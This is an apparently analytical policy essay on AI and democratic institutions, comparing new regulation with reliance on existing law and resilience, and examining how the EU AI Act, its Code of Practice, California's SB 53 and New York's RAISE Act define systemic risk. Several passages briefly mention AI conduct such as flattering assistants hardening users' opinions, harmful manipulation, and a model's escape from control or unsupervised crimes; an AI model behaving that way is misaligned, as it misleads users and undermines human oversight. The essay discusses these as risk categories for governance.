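Congestion is the easiest of these failures to illustrate with numbers. Suppose an agency proposes a rule on home heating and has enough staff to read 20,000 public comments, but receives 1,000,000. An AI model drafted every comment, but each is lawful, and a real person approved it and sent it once.

At 15 minutes each, 20,000 comments take 5,000 hours, or about three people's work for a year. A million would take 250,000 hours. With the same staff, the agency can read 2% of the million comments properly or look at each for 18 seconds. Suppose 500 senders know something important that the agency doesn't, such as a dangerous fault in a common boiler. If staff pick comments at random, they will read about 10 of those 500. They cannot identify the informed comments by writing quality, because the model has made every comment fluent.

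A rule about models or their outputs would not have prevented this. If five companies' models each drafted 200,000 of the comments, each company would have seen only ordinary requests for help with a letter, and a content filter would have found nothing to block. A ban on drafting comments would shut out people who write poorly or in a second language, and would protect the agency only by making it harder to comment.

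Real campaigns can also send messages in people's names without their consent. Government Technology describes a campaign that sent more than 20,000 messages to Southern California's air regulator. Staff became suspicious and asked some of the supposed senders whether they had agreed to send them. Identity checks can catch this abuse, but every sender in the imagined case would pass them.

The agency could, however, use software to sort the million comments into a few hundred distinct arguments, and staff could then study examples of each. The US tax authority, the IRS, is considering AI tools to analyse comments, and its lawyers are examining whether the law allows them, according to CFO Brew's *IRS turn to AI to tackle deluge of public comments*. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that sorting errors would then determine who gets a hearing. They suggest panels of randomly selected citizens,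 or platforms on which people vote on statements instead of submitting their own text. H.R. 9643, a more modest proposal before the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), would require each federal agency to set a policy on computer-generated and mass comments.

All of these measures apply to the institution, not the model. The example is therefore a good argument against relying on model rules alone, but a weaker one for a new AI law.

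Recorded increases are also far smaller than fiftyfold. Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026) reports that Transport for London received a record number of information requests in 2025–26, but only 5% more than at its previous peak. The length of submissions may matter more. Deborah Evans, who heads an association of council lawyers, said that complaints to British councils were once about two pages long and that most are now roughly ten times longer. Webtekno's *ChatGPT Sonrası Resmî Dilekçelerde Dev Artış* reports a nearly fivefold rise since 2022 in submissions to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, although the timing alone does not prove that AI caused it. The same article describes a study of 11 legal systems by Chris Schmitz, who found that most submissions were legitimate claims from real people. Part of the increase therefore comes from people using rights that paperwork had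 previously discouraged them from using.

Some institutions have responded by narrowing access. Ombudsmen are limiting the length of complaints, and one British MP's office has stopped answering automated letter-writing campaigns, according to UA.News' *British institutions report influx of AI-generated complaints*. These limits save staff time, but badly designed ones will mostly deter people without a lawyer to shorten their complaints.

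### When to act before there is proof

Slow harms raise the question of when a government should act without waiting for proof. Compact argues that society should act early wherever AI directly threatens how democracy works. It says that nobody can predict how AI will develop, and that many disputes about its use are moral and political, with no single right answer. A democracy settles such disputes through debate and legislation and can correct its mistakes the same way, but if that process breaks, the democracy may have no way to repair it.

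One difficulty is who decides what counts as a threat. Compact concedes that people can disagree about what democracy is and when it stops working. It also recognises that governments, which write the rules, are among the bodies most able to cause serious harm with AI. A ruling party could declare a critical chatbot a threat to democracy and describe its own surveillance of protesters as public safety.

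Compact cites the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought the important question was how citizens could remove unfit rulers peacefully. That suggests a narrower test of whether a use of AI makes it harder to vote out, or lawfully restrain, the people in power. Secret police tracking of opposition meetings clearly does. A politically slanted chatbot might, depending on how many people use it and what else they read. The million comments probably do not, because voters can still remove the ministers responsible, so the agency can risk some trial and error.

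This test works better for the balance of power than for shared reality. A court can establish whether the police tracked a meeting, but supporters of narrow rules want to keep officials from deciding questions such as whether voters are too misinformed to choose freely.

Dividing the decision among several bodies would make abuse harder. A legislature could ban a practice for two years, after which the ban would lapse unless members renewed it. Courts could review the ban in the meantime. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues would add citizens' assemblies, whose recommendations regulators would have to adopt or publicly reject with reasons. Taiwan used a similar method in 2024, when 447 randomly selected citizens met online to discuss deepfake advertisements. A law followed with support from several parties. These safeguards depend on independent courts and a real opposition. If a government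 already controls both, giving it the power to act early against "threats to democracy" would probably make things worse.

### Whether AI only strengthens old trends

Critics can fairly say that much of this happened before generative AI. After the 2020 US election, activists sent so many records requests to local offices that Maricopa County in Arizona had to divert staff from running elections. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received almost 22 million comments on its plan to change internet rules, as *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* recounts. Supporters of wider rules acknowledge these earlier cases, and Smuha warns that treating a general social risk as specific to AI may be counterproductive.

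Only about 6% of the 2017 comments were unique, so simple text-matching could have found most of the copies. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported in July 2026 that AI can now write a slightly different comment for each person, which makes near-duplicates harder for the IRS to identify. Better software may solve that problem, but the IRS did not yet have it and had no policy on mass comments.

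Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that AI might weaken ordinary people's position in the economy, politics, public debate and the military at the same time. In the past, people who lost influence in one area could often use their strength in another, for instance by threatening unrest when the rich had captured the government. Losing influence in all four areas at once would be new, they argue, even though each loss has precedents.

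Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) go further in *The Digital Gorilla*, arguing that earlier technologies amplified the power of people and institutions, whereas some AI systems now exercise power themselves. The case for wider rules does not depend on this claim, because a technology can also create a need for new rules by making an existing problem worse. Carts collided long before cars existed, but cities needed many more traffic rules once cars were common.

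The objection is stronger against rules written only for AI. If an agency cannot keep up with the comments it receives, a law on mass comments from any source will probably last longer than one on AI-written comments, and officials will not have to guess how each comment was written.

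## The case for relying on existing law and resilience

Other people want no new AI law, or want legislatures to wait, for reasons that have little in common. Some researchers think a society protects itself best by strengthening its hospitals, newspapers and courts, so that it can absorb harm from any source. Defenders of free expression fear giving officials power over what people may say and read. Governments competing for technological leadership worry that rules will slow their companies.

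### How institutions set the pace

The best-known version of the resilience argument is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can keep under control, and they expect its largest effects to take decades to arrive. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so the word does not mean minor.

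They describe the steps between a new capability and its effects. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies turn it into products. People then learn to use the products, and eventually organisations and laws change to suit them. There are delays at each step. A model that passes the bar exam is not yet a product a law firm can rely on, and factories had to reorganise before they gained much from electricity.

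Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) argues that harm occurs when people deploy AI, so society has many chances to intervene after a company has built a model. Its best example of existing law limiting harm is medicine, where malpractice liability, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices all discourage doctors from handing over their judgement to AI. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but that included using it to transcribe dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

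Fewer such safeguards protect shared reality, since nobody needs a licence or an employer's permission to ask a chatbot about an election. The guide acknowledges that AI companions and the harms of flattering chatbots surprised most observers. It also reports that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users tried the "thinking" models on a given day, almost a year after their release, and that use rose sharply once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. The slow uptake had looked like a matter of habit, but it depended partly on the product's design.

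Institutions do not always adopt AI cautiously either. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI adoption in critical US infrastructure is happening faster than the ability to guard against the risks is developing.

### What a resilience programme would contain

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), a reply to the writer Derek Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that slow institutions offer no protection against attackers, who can use a new model immediately. Their case on misuse depends on whether defenders can benefit from AI as much as attackers do.

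Kapoor and Narayanan call a government measure more "extraordinary" the more it acts on predicted harm, restricts people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking. Limits on who may obtain powerful models are extraordinary by this standard, and Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that such limits would last. Nuclear controls work to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and models anyone can use are only months behind the best. To keep the limits effective, a government would have to restrict openly released models, then ordinary paid access, and perhaps the movement of researchers.

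Kapoor and Narayanan would focus on defences instead. For cybersecurity, they want AI-assisted security testing of schools, hospitals and power grids, and they want rewards for reporting flaws to extend beyond technology companies' products. Against biological attacks, they propose better screening of synthetic biology orders, tracking dangerous materials, and having trusted experts try to get past the controls. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan adds a free press, fair labour markets, AI literacy, worker training and open data.

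The history of computer worms partly supports the case for resilience. Governments did not restrict computers or the internet when worms began to spread. Software makers improved browsers and operating systems, and organisations got better at installing patches. But in the early years, 15-year-olds could take major shopping sites offline, and Kapoor and Narayanan think it plausible that government action could have reduced the damage.

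The programme covers attacks in detail but addresses a slow loss of trust in much less detail. For example, screening synthetic biology orders is a procedure someone could start next month, while "free press" appears on a slide only as an aim. The 2025 guide admits that the original essay should have been clearer about resilience to "more diffuse risks".

Kapoor and Narayanan support some new rules. They list transparency requirements, audits and legal protection for safety researchers as points on which they agree with people more worried about AI, and much of California's SB 53 would fit that list. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, therefore goes too far in taking their thesis to mean that AI safety laws would be premature because they would aim at the wrong targets. RAND (2026), a US research organisation, also distinguishes resilience from doing nothing, as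 governments did about social media, and from waiting to see.

### What changed in November 2026

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) keep the central claim that human and organisational change limits the speed of AI's effects, but they are more concerned about the rest.

One change concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor thought the field was nowhere near it and did not expect it to lead to superintelligence, although they conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if it happened. The new text takes the prospect more seriously and sets out a plan for regular tests to give early warning. In the first test, expert reviewers rejected research papers written by AI agents. Kapoor and colleagues see much faster progress on tasks where success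 is easy to check.

The other change is that the 2026 text calls for "dramatic institutional change", whereas the 2025 essay held that people could stay in control of AI without drastic policy measures. The 2026 text also criticises people who treat existing professions and regulations as fixed. For instance, clinical trials will still take years even if AI finds promising drugs faster, so Kapoor and colleagues ask whether regulators could safely speed up the trials.

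This makes the newer text poor support for the claim that existing law is enough. It also complicates the original argument, in which slow procedures gave society time to notice mistakes. Removing a delay may also remove a safeguard, so reformers would need to know which delays protect people.

### The danger of an official truth

Supporters of narrow rules do not want officials to judge opinions. Defenders of free expression also object to laws against plain falsehoods.

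In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on lying about receiving military medals. The lie was easy to check and few people would defend it. Even so, four of the six justices in the majority warned that if the government could punish this lie, it could list other subjects on which false statements would be crimes, with no clear limit. A federal court in California has since blocked a state law on election deepfakes on free-speech grounds.

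Giving officials the power to remove false claims could damage shared reality even if they used it honestly. When officials remove a claim, readers cannot easily tell whether it was false or merely embarrassing, and they may start to doubt true official statements too. If the officials are wrong, they have silenced the people best placed to correct them.

Large numbers make this worse. Suppose a law requires platforms to remove false posts, and 1% of a million posts are false. A filter that correctly classifies 95% of true posts and 95% of false ones would remove 9,500 of the 10,000 false posts. It would also remove 49,500 true posts, about five for every false one removed. Appeals to human reviewers could restore some of the true posts, but probably after the public had lost interest.

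Kapoor and Narayanan give two American precedents. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. The government also restricted encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and the executive branch later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

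The final bomb-making law suggests that a legislature can respond to the objection by punishing people who knowingly help with fraud or impersonation, without making falsehood itself an offence. Not all civil-liberties groups oppose AI regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), for example, called the White House's plan for a national AI law "light on protection", according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

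The objection also applies to some of the narrower proposals. A government that can block a company from releasing a model, even on grounds of biological risk, can pressure the company over the model's outputs. But the First Amendment restrains only the government. Developers already decide which political questions their chatbots will answer and how, so public debate would still be under some central control if the government stayed out.

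### Competition and the case for a single rule

President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2026 that AI was "almost completely good". News reports differ on what kind of regulation he then said he opposed. Hindustan Times' *AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled* quotes him as opposing "robust regulation", while Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) quotes him as opposing "globalist regulation", which would cover only international rules.

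His administration has acted against both kinds. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, reports that Washington planned to press other G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies. At home, an executive order of December 2025 set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that a bill on frontier models was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), and the bill died. (In practice, the same administration has begun to influence when companies release their most capable models.)

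The main reason given for relying on existing law and resilience is the race with China. A country that binds its own companies while its rival does not may lose its lead and, with it, influence over how others use the technology. This is a fair argument against acting alone, but a much weaker one against an agreement that binds both countries, provided each can check that the other complies.

The argument against differing state laws is more practical. Matt Schruers heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), he points to laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. A large company can pay lawyers to sort this out, but a small one might leave the state.

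CCIA also estimates that federal preemption, in which national law overrides state law, would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. A company that builds frontier models may face less conflict between these laws than their number suggests. Utah's failed bill, for example, used the same computing threshold, revenue threshold and 15-day reporting deadline as California's law.

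Supporting a single national standard is different from opposing all regulation. The executive order targets state laws without replacing them with a national standard. If it succeeded before Congress acted, risks those laws now cover would become scope gaps. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and let states handle deepfakes, fraud and children's safety. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections.

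Congress is moving towards a minimum standard. As first written, the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would have barred states from imposing additional duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November its Democratic co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed letting more protective state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers that month. A federal law that removes stricter state rules therefore now looks less likely.

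The European Commission made a milder case for delay when it proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025. It argued that the technical standards for high-risk AI were late and that many member states had not set up the necessary authorities. Companies would have had to comply before they had detailed guidance on how to do so. The Commission also wanted to cut paperwork, especially for smaller firms, as part of a wider effort to make European business more competitive.

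This argument supports putting the rules in a sensible order, but it does not imply that they are wrong. During the 16-month postponement, people who lose a job or a loan because of an AI system must rely mostly on older law. The delay will have been worthwhile if the standards and authorities are ready when it ends; otherwise, the same argument will support another delay.

### Testing existing law on a lawful harm

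Fraud, defamation and discrimination are already illegal, with or without AI. Existing law may be enough for many harms to individuals, but aggregate harm is harder for it to address.

Suppose an AI assistant accurately answers questions about a town's schools, roads and council meetings, using facts from the local newspaper. Residents like the answers and stop visiting the newspaper's website. The newspaper loses its advertisers and closes. Reporters no longer attend council meetings, and soon the assistant has little to pass on. The town has lost one of its main ways of checking facts together, even though nobody has lied.

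| Existing law | What it usually requires | How it applies here |
|---|---|---|
| Defamation | A false statement that damages someone's reputation | The answers are accurate |
| Consumer protection | Deceptive or unfair treatment of customers | The assistant does what it promised |
| Copyright | Copying of protected expression | Facts are free to reuse, though copying whole articles to obtain them may not be lawful |
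| Competition law | Usually an agreement between rivals or abuse of market power | Attracting readers with a better product is lawful, but forcing unfair terms on publishers may not be |
| Public nuisance | Unreasonable interference with a right the public shares | A court would have to recognise a public right to local reporting |

The newspaper might have a claim under copyright or competition law. The residents have lost something too, but they probably would not have a claim under either. Public nuisance law comes closest to covering the residents because it protects a community as well as its individual members.

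A lawsuit in California will show how far existing law can be used to address systemic AI risks. Nagle (2026), in *Just the Docs*, reports that four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in November 2026. They sued only under the state's Unfair Competition Law, alleging that the companies created a public nuisance through the risk of cyberattacks and other catastrophes. They want the court to stop the companies from building or deploying anything more capable than their current best models.

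Existing law will do nothing about the risk if the judge rejects the claim, but if the judge grants everything the nonprofits ask for, one court will freeze an industry under a law that was not written for AI. Businesses often prefer existing law because it is predictable, but here they cannot know what to expect until the court rules.

### Who would pay for resilience

A resilience programme could help the imagined town by paying for reporters. Hiring two reporters per town at $80,000 a year each would cost $48 million a year across 300 such towns. Somebody would have to raise the money, choose the towns and check whether the reporting was good. If a ministry chose which newspapers to fund, it would gain the kind of influence over news that defenders of free expression fear. Vouchers that residents could spend on a newspaper of their choice would reduce that influence, but an agency would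 still have to run the scheme.

Resilience therefore needs money and a responsible body, just as regulation does. Kapoor and Narayanan largely admit this. Their programme requires Congress to pass laws and provide funds, agencies to work together, and someone to build early warning systems. They doubt that the US federal government does any of this well, and they think its weakness helps explain why restricting a few companies is tempting.

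The competition argument often conflicts with the case for resilience. The December 2025 order makes states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the part of a federal broadband fund meant for purposes other than building networks. Under the programme's original rules, states could spend such money on resilience measures such as digital skills and cybersecurity training. A G20 without new oversight bodies would also have fewer places to coordinate early warnings. Narayanan's slides advise governments to put spreading AI through the economy ahead of inventing better models, a priority that governments in a race do not usually share.

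Resilience and risk management can be compatible with competitiveness. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that both belong at the core of a competitive national strategy. A government that accepted this argument would have to fund them.

Private money may fill part of the gap. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience", according to ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*. The more than 50 experts ITPro consulted did not fully agree on what the term means, so it will be hard to judge whether the money achieves its purpose. Voters also cannot remove a foundation's board if it neglects the towns or hospitals that need help most.

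Kapoor and Narayanan see it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, but others still bear costs. A hospital that hires security staff because attacks have become cheaper pays for a risk it did not create, and so do its patients or taxpayers. Governments could shift some of that cost to developers through a levy, but that would require a new law.

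## Whether the laws' definitions cover systemic risks

How much new law governments need depends partly on what existing laws cover, which is largely a matter of wording. A statute's definitions can exclude a serious risk because it builds up too slowly, or because an ordinary model causes it as easily as an advanced one.

### The conditions in Article 3(65)

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to "high-impact capabilities", has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through the value chain. Capabilities are high-impact if they match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.

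The market impact can come from harm to society as a whole, which could include damage to elections, trust in the news or checks on power. The definition is narrow mainly because of the word "specific", for which Hacker and colleagues give three possible readings.

The strictest reading of "specific" is that the kind of risk must be new with the most advanced models. Hardly any risk would qualify, because older models can also help people write disinformation or attack computers. The loosest reading is that the risk need only come from something the most advanced models can do, even if less advanced models can do it too. False statements on a large scale would count, because producing fluent text would be enough. Under a middle reading, a risk is specific if the probability and severity of harm, taken together, are significantly higher with the most advanced models than with others.

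Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open definition, but they conclude that the reading based on the level of risk prevails. The AI Act elsewhere defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, and one of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) describes systemic risks as growing with a model's capabilities. The loosest reading fits poorly with the rest of the Act, because Article 51 ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and training computation, which would make little sense for abilities that every chatbot has.

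Suppose a group has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a dangerous pathogen with a two-year-old model and a 1 in 1,000 chance with a frontier model. The tenfold increase makes the risk specific to frontier models. Suppose also that political messages from either model change the minds of 3 in 100 readers. The newer model adds nothing to this risk, so Article 3(65) leaves it out, however many people read the messages. A rough test is whether the harm would shrink much if the developer went back to an older model.

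When small models become as persuasive as large ones, persuasion is no longer specific to the large ones, so the definition stops covering it just as more people become able to misuse it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that "high-impact" does not refer to a fixed level and that the Commission expects the level to change. Hacker and colleagues call this a moving target, since an older model can lose its status while people still use it in the same way.

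False statements are hard to fit within the definition. In one comparison that Hacker and colleagues cite, GPT-3.5 hallucinated at a rate of 40% and its successor GPT-4 at 29%. Both models are now old, but if better models make fewer errors, the risk per answer is lower at the frontier. The definition would then cover hallucinations only if people believed an advanced model's errors more readily or acted on them in more harmful ways. Hacker and colleagues see at best "a narrow road" to that conclusion.

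They are more confident that the text covers discrimination. Studies disagree on whether larger models are more biased, but businesses use the most advanced models for more purposes, so bias in those models does more damage. This argument stretches the text, because wide use depends on price and marketing as well as capability. If a court accepted it, many other society-wide harms would qualify for the same reason.

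The market condition could exclude non-economic harms. The EU based the AI Act on its treaty power to harmonise rules for the internal market, so a judge could read "impact on the Union market" as economic impact. A decline in trust that cost nobody any money might then fail the test. Hacker and colleagues favour a wider reading, in which fundamental rights are part of the legal structure of the market, though they admit the wording is not conclusive. The DSA rests on the same treaty power but has no such condition. The dispute may matter less in practice, because damage on this scale usually has economic effects too. Biased hiring software, for instance, keeps people out of jobs that would suit them.

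The AI Act's value chain condition is probably the easiest to meet. It requires only that a model's impact can spread through the value chain, into the products that other businesses build on the model, and this is likely to be true of any popular model that outside developers can use. The DSA is concerned with spread among users, as when people share a post, so it better fits a rumour that starts with a chatbot and passes from person to person.

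### What the compute threshold misses

Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act defines systemic risk, but a provider has to assess systemic risks only if its model meets the criteria in Article 51. The Act presumes that a model meets them if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

A common estimate of training computation is six operations times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. By this estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10^23 operations, roughly a fourteenth of the threshold.

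In its guidelines, the Commission defends using computation as a threshold because it combines a model's size and the amount of training data in a single number, which providers can estimate fairly easily. They can do this before training starts, which gives regulators early notice. The Commission also calls computation an "imperfect proxy" for capability. *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), from CERRE, a European research centre on regulation, criticises the reliance on a one-dimensional threshold as a shift away from the Act's original technologically neutral approach.

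The threshold is based on how much computation a developer used to train a model, not on where people use it. A small model that hundreds of hospitals depend on can do more damage than a huge one with few users. Developers can also now get more capability out of the same computation, so some models below the threshold outperform older ones above it.

The presumption now covers more models than lawmakers had in mind. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany had asked for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. The Commission can change the threshold without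 a new law. Raising it would please people who want rules for only a few companies, but it would not address small models used in important places.

A provider above the threshold can argue that its model does not belong in the class, but it must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Hacker and colleagues think a model with near-perfect safeguards should fall outside the class because it poses no real systemic risk. The Commission rejects that argument in its guidelines. The model stays in the class, and its safeguards count towards the provider's duty to reduce the risk. The Commission's approach seems safer, because otherwise a company could avoid supervision by citing its safeguards, and nobody would then check them.

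The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Act's criteria include the number of users, and the Act presumes a high market impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. Commission guidance adds that autonomy and tool use can be decisive for models that power AI agents.

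Designation might therefore cover the small model that the hospitals use. But it adds to the list of models without changing the definition of the risk. The provider would have to assess "systemic risks", which Article 3(65) still ties to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and could answer that its small model has no such capabilities. Legislators presumably intended designation to have some effect, so a court might read the definition more broadly in such a case.

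### The Code's two lists

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) identify risks in two ways, which the Code sets out in a measure on risk identification and an appendix.

| | Risks to consider | Specified systemic risks |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Examples include risks to democratic processes, freedom of expression and information, non-discrimination, privacy, the environment, economic security and critical infrastructure, and risks from false content and concentration of power | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation |
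| What a signatory does | Draws on the examples to compile a list, then decides which of the listed risks are systemic | Assesses all four every time |
| Can the signatory drop a risk? | Yes, after analysing it | No |

For the first list, the important step is deciding which risks are systemic. The Code makes the three conditions of Article 3(65) "essential characteristics" at this step, so the argument over the word "specific" applies here too, and the company is the first to decide it.

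The Code allows companies to reach opposite conclusions about whether concentration of power is a risk specific to a model's high-impact capabilities. One company might list the risk, then reasonably decide that it is not specific, because governments depended on software suppliers long before chatbots existed and contracts matter more than how capable the model is. The company would then drop the risk, and the later steps of analysis, risk limits and safeguards would not apply to it. Another company might reason that the risk is specific, because only a very capable model could replace enough officials and soldiers that a ruler no longer needed their cooperation. That company would have to go on to assess the risk.

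The Code provides weak evidence that "specific" means something more than a higher level of risk. It lists a risk that "increases with model capabilities" as a contributing characteristic, which can support a finding but is not essential. The drafters had little reason to list both if "specific" meant much the same thing. The evidence is weak because the Act prevails over the Code where the two conflict, but it suggests that a company looking for a reason to drop a risk could find one.

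Hacker and colleagues object most to the second list leaving out fundamental rights. The Code does mention discrimination and hallucination elsewhere, as model tendencies that might give rise to systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues think this leaves it uncertain whether companies or the AI Office will ever examine them.

Harmful manipulation is on the Code's mandatory list of risks, so shared reality has some protection. But the Code describes it as "strategic distortion" of behaviour or beliefs by "targeting" large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. "Strategic" and "targeting" suggest that someone, or perhaps the model itself, is pursuing an aim. This description fits a foreign influence campaign well, but not cases where flattering assistants harden their users' opinions as a side effect of training, or where people publish more plausible material than anyone can check.

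### Deaths and dollars in the American laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate "catastrophic" risk. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a summary by the law firm Goodwin, contrasts this focus with more immediate concerns such as bias, misinformation and privacy. An earlier version of SB 53 set the threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law lowered it to 50, which widens its coverage somewhat, but only for the same kind of harm.

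Both statutes require the harm to arise "from a single incident". This requirement almost certainly applies to deaths as well as property damage, even though the words come straight after the phrase about property damage in the Californian text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces. The same clause lists the three kinds of conduct that count (help with weapons, unsupervised crime and escape from control). If the clause did not apply to deaths, the law would cover any 51 deaths to which a frontier model materially contributed, whatever the model had done. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same sentence.

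Neither law defines "incident", so whether losses reach the threshold can depend on how they are grouped. Suppose criminals use a frontier model to steal $20,000 from each of 100,000 people. The total loss is $2 billion, twice the threshold, but if thousands of unconnected criminals are responsible, no single incident comes close to it. If one AI agent carried out all the thefts unsupervised, a prosecutor could argue that they were one incident.

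Other harms fall outside the definitions even though they happen all at once. A model that changed the result of a national election overnight would fall outside both laws, because the harm would not be to life or property. The laws also would not apply if many investment firms' models recommended selling on the same afternoon and shareholders lost billions. Bad advice is not one of the three kinds of conduct, and the RAISE Act expressly excludes losses in the value of shares. Slow harms, such as a country's loss of trust in its newspapers, fit the definitions even less well because nobody could identify a single incident in which they occurred.

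Both laws also exclude risks from the federal government's lawful activities, so a federal agency's lawful use of a model for surveillance could not count as a catastrophic risk, however large its effects.

### What company frameworks cover

Company safety frameworks could fill some of these gaps, as OpenAI's did for a while. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, saying it would handle it through its rules on model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

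OpenAI covered manipulation again in 2026, in a separate document written to meet legal requirements. This document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, is both the company's published framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the Code. It uses "systemic" to mean both catastrophic risk in California's sense and systemic risk in the AI Act's sense. Its fuller definition is closer to California's, since it refers to "severe harm" and includes the state's single-incident test for deaths and losses. The word "includes" in the definition leaves room for other harms, but the framework then lists only the Code's four specified risks and omits concentration of power.

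Of the four risks, only harmful manipulation has no tiers. Cyber offence, weapons and loss of control each have three, which describe what a model at that level could do. OpenAI reports that it currently estimates the probability and severity of harm for these three risks and is still at an early stage with manipulation. The Code lists such an estimate as part of the analysis of every identified risk. On a plain reading, OpenAI's analysis of manipulation does not yet include everything the Code describes. This is an effectiveness gap, because a rule already covers the risk.

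OpenAI explains that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. This is reasonable for influence operations, since a company that hosts a model can see when a group of accounts behaves alike. But monitoring does not help once people run a model on their own computers, and it is unlikely to reveal a slant in the assistant's ordinary answers, because there is no suspicious account to find.

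Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. It set a threshold for models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Anthropic's policy still did not cover manipulation when METR made its comparison three months later. The difference matters less in Europe, where both companies have signed the Code and must assess manipulation.

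Even a promise in a voluntary framework may be hard to enforce. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the framework they publish, but it defines that framework as a plan for managing catastrophic risk. If a company added a chapter on manipulation and then ignored it, California probably could not penalize the company under that duty.

### Four cases

The table applies the main laws to four imagined cases. (It omits the Digital Markets Act, which concerns competition and has no category of systemic risk, and the Council of Europe convention, which is not yet in force.)

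| Case | AI Act and Code | DSA | SB 53 and RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A frontier model helps someone make a biological weapon | Covered; signatories must always assess this risk | Of little use, unless instructions spread on a very large platform | Covered if one incident could pass the threshold for deaths or damage |
| A campaign uses a small open model to persuade voters | The rules on systemic risk do not apply; a ban on manipulative techniques might | Covers the very large platforms where the messages spread | Not covered |
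| An assistant with a billion users shifts their views slightly | Must be assessed if the shift is strategic; otherwise the provider may decide that it is not systemic | Covered if the Commission designates the service | Not covered |
| A ministry comes to depend on one AI supplier | Signatories must consider concentration of power but can drop it | Not covered | Not covered |

Lawmakers wrote the rules for the weapons case, in which the older model would be much less help, one attack could kill thousands, and the developer is a large company.

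In the campaign case, suppose the organisers download the model with 8 billion parameters and train it further on 100 million tokens of political messages. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, people who modify a model take on a provider's duties only if they use more than a third of the computation used to train the original. A third is about 2.4 × 10^23 operations here, and the campaign needs about 5 × 10^18, roughly 50,000 times less. Even if the organisers exceeded that threshold, the Commission would generally limit their duties to documenting their changes.

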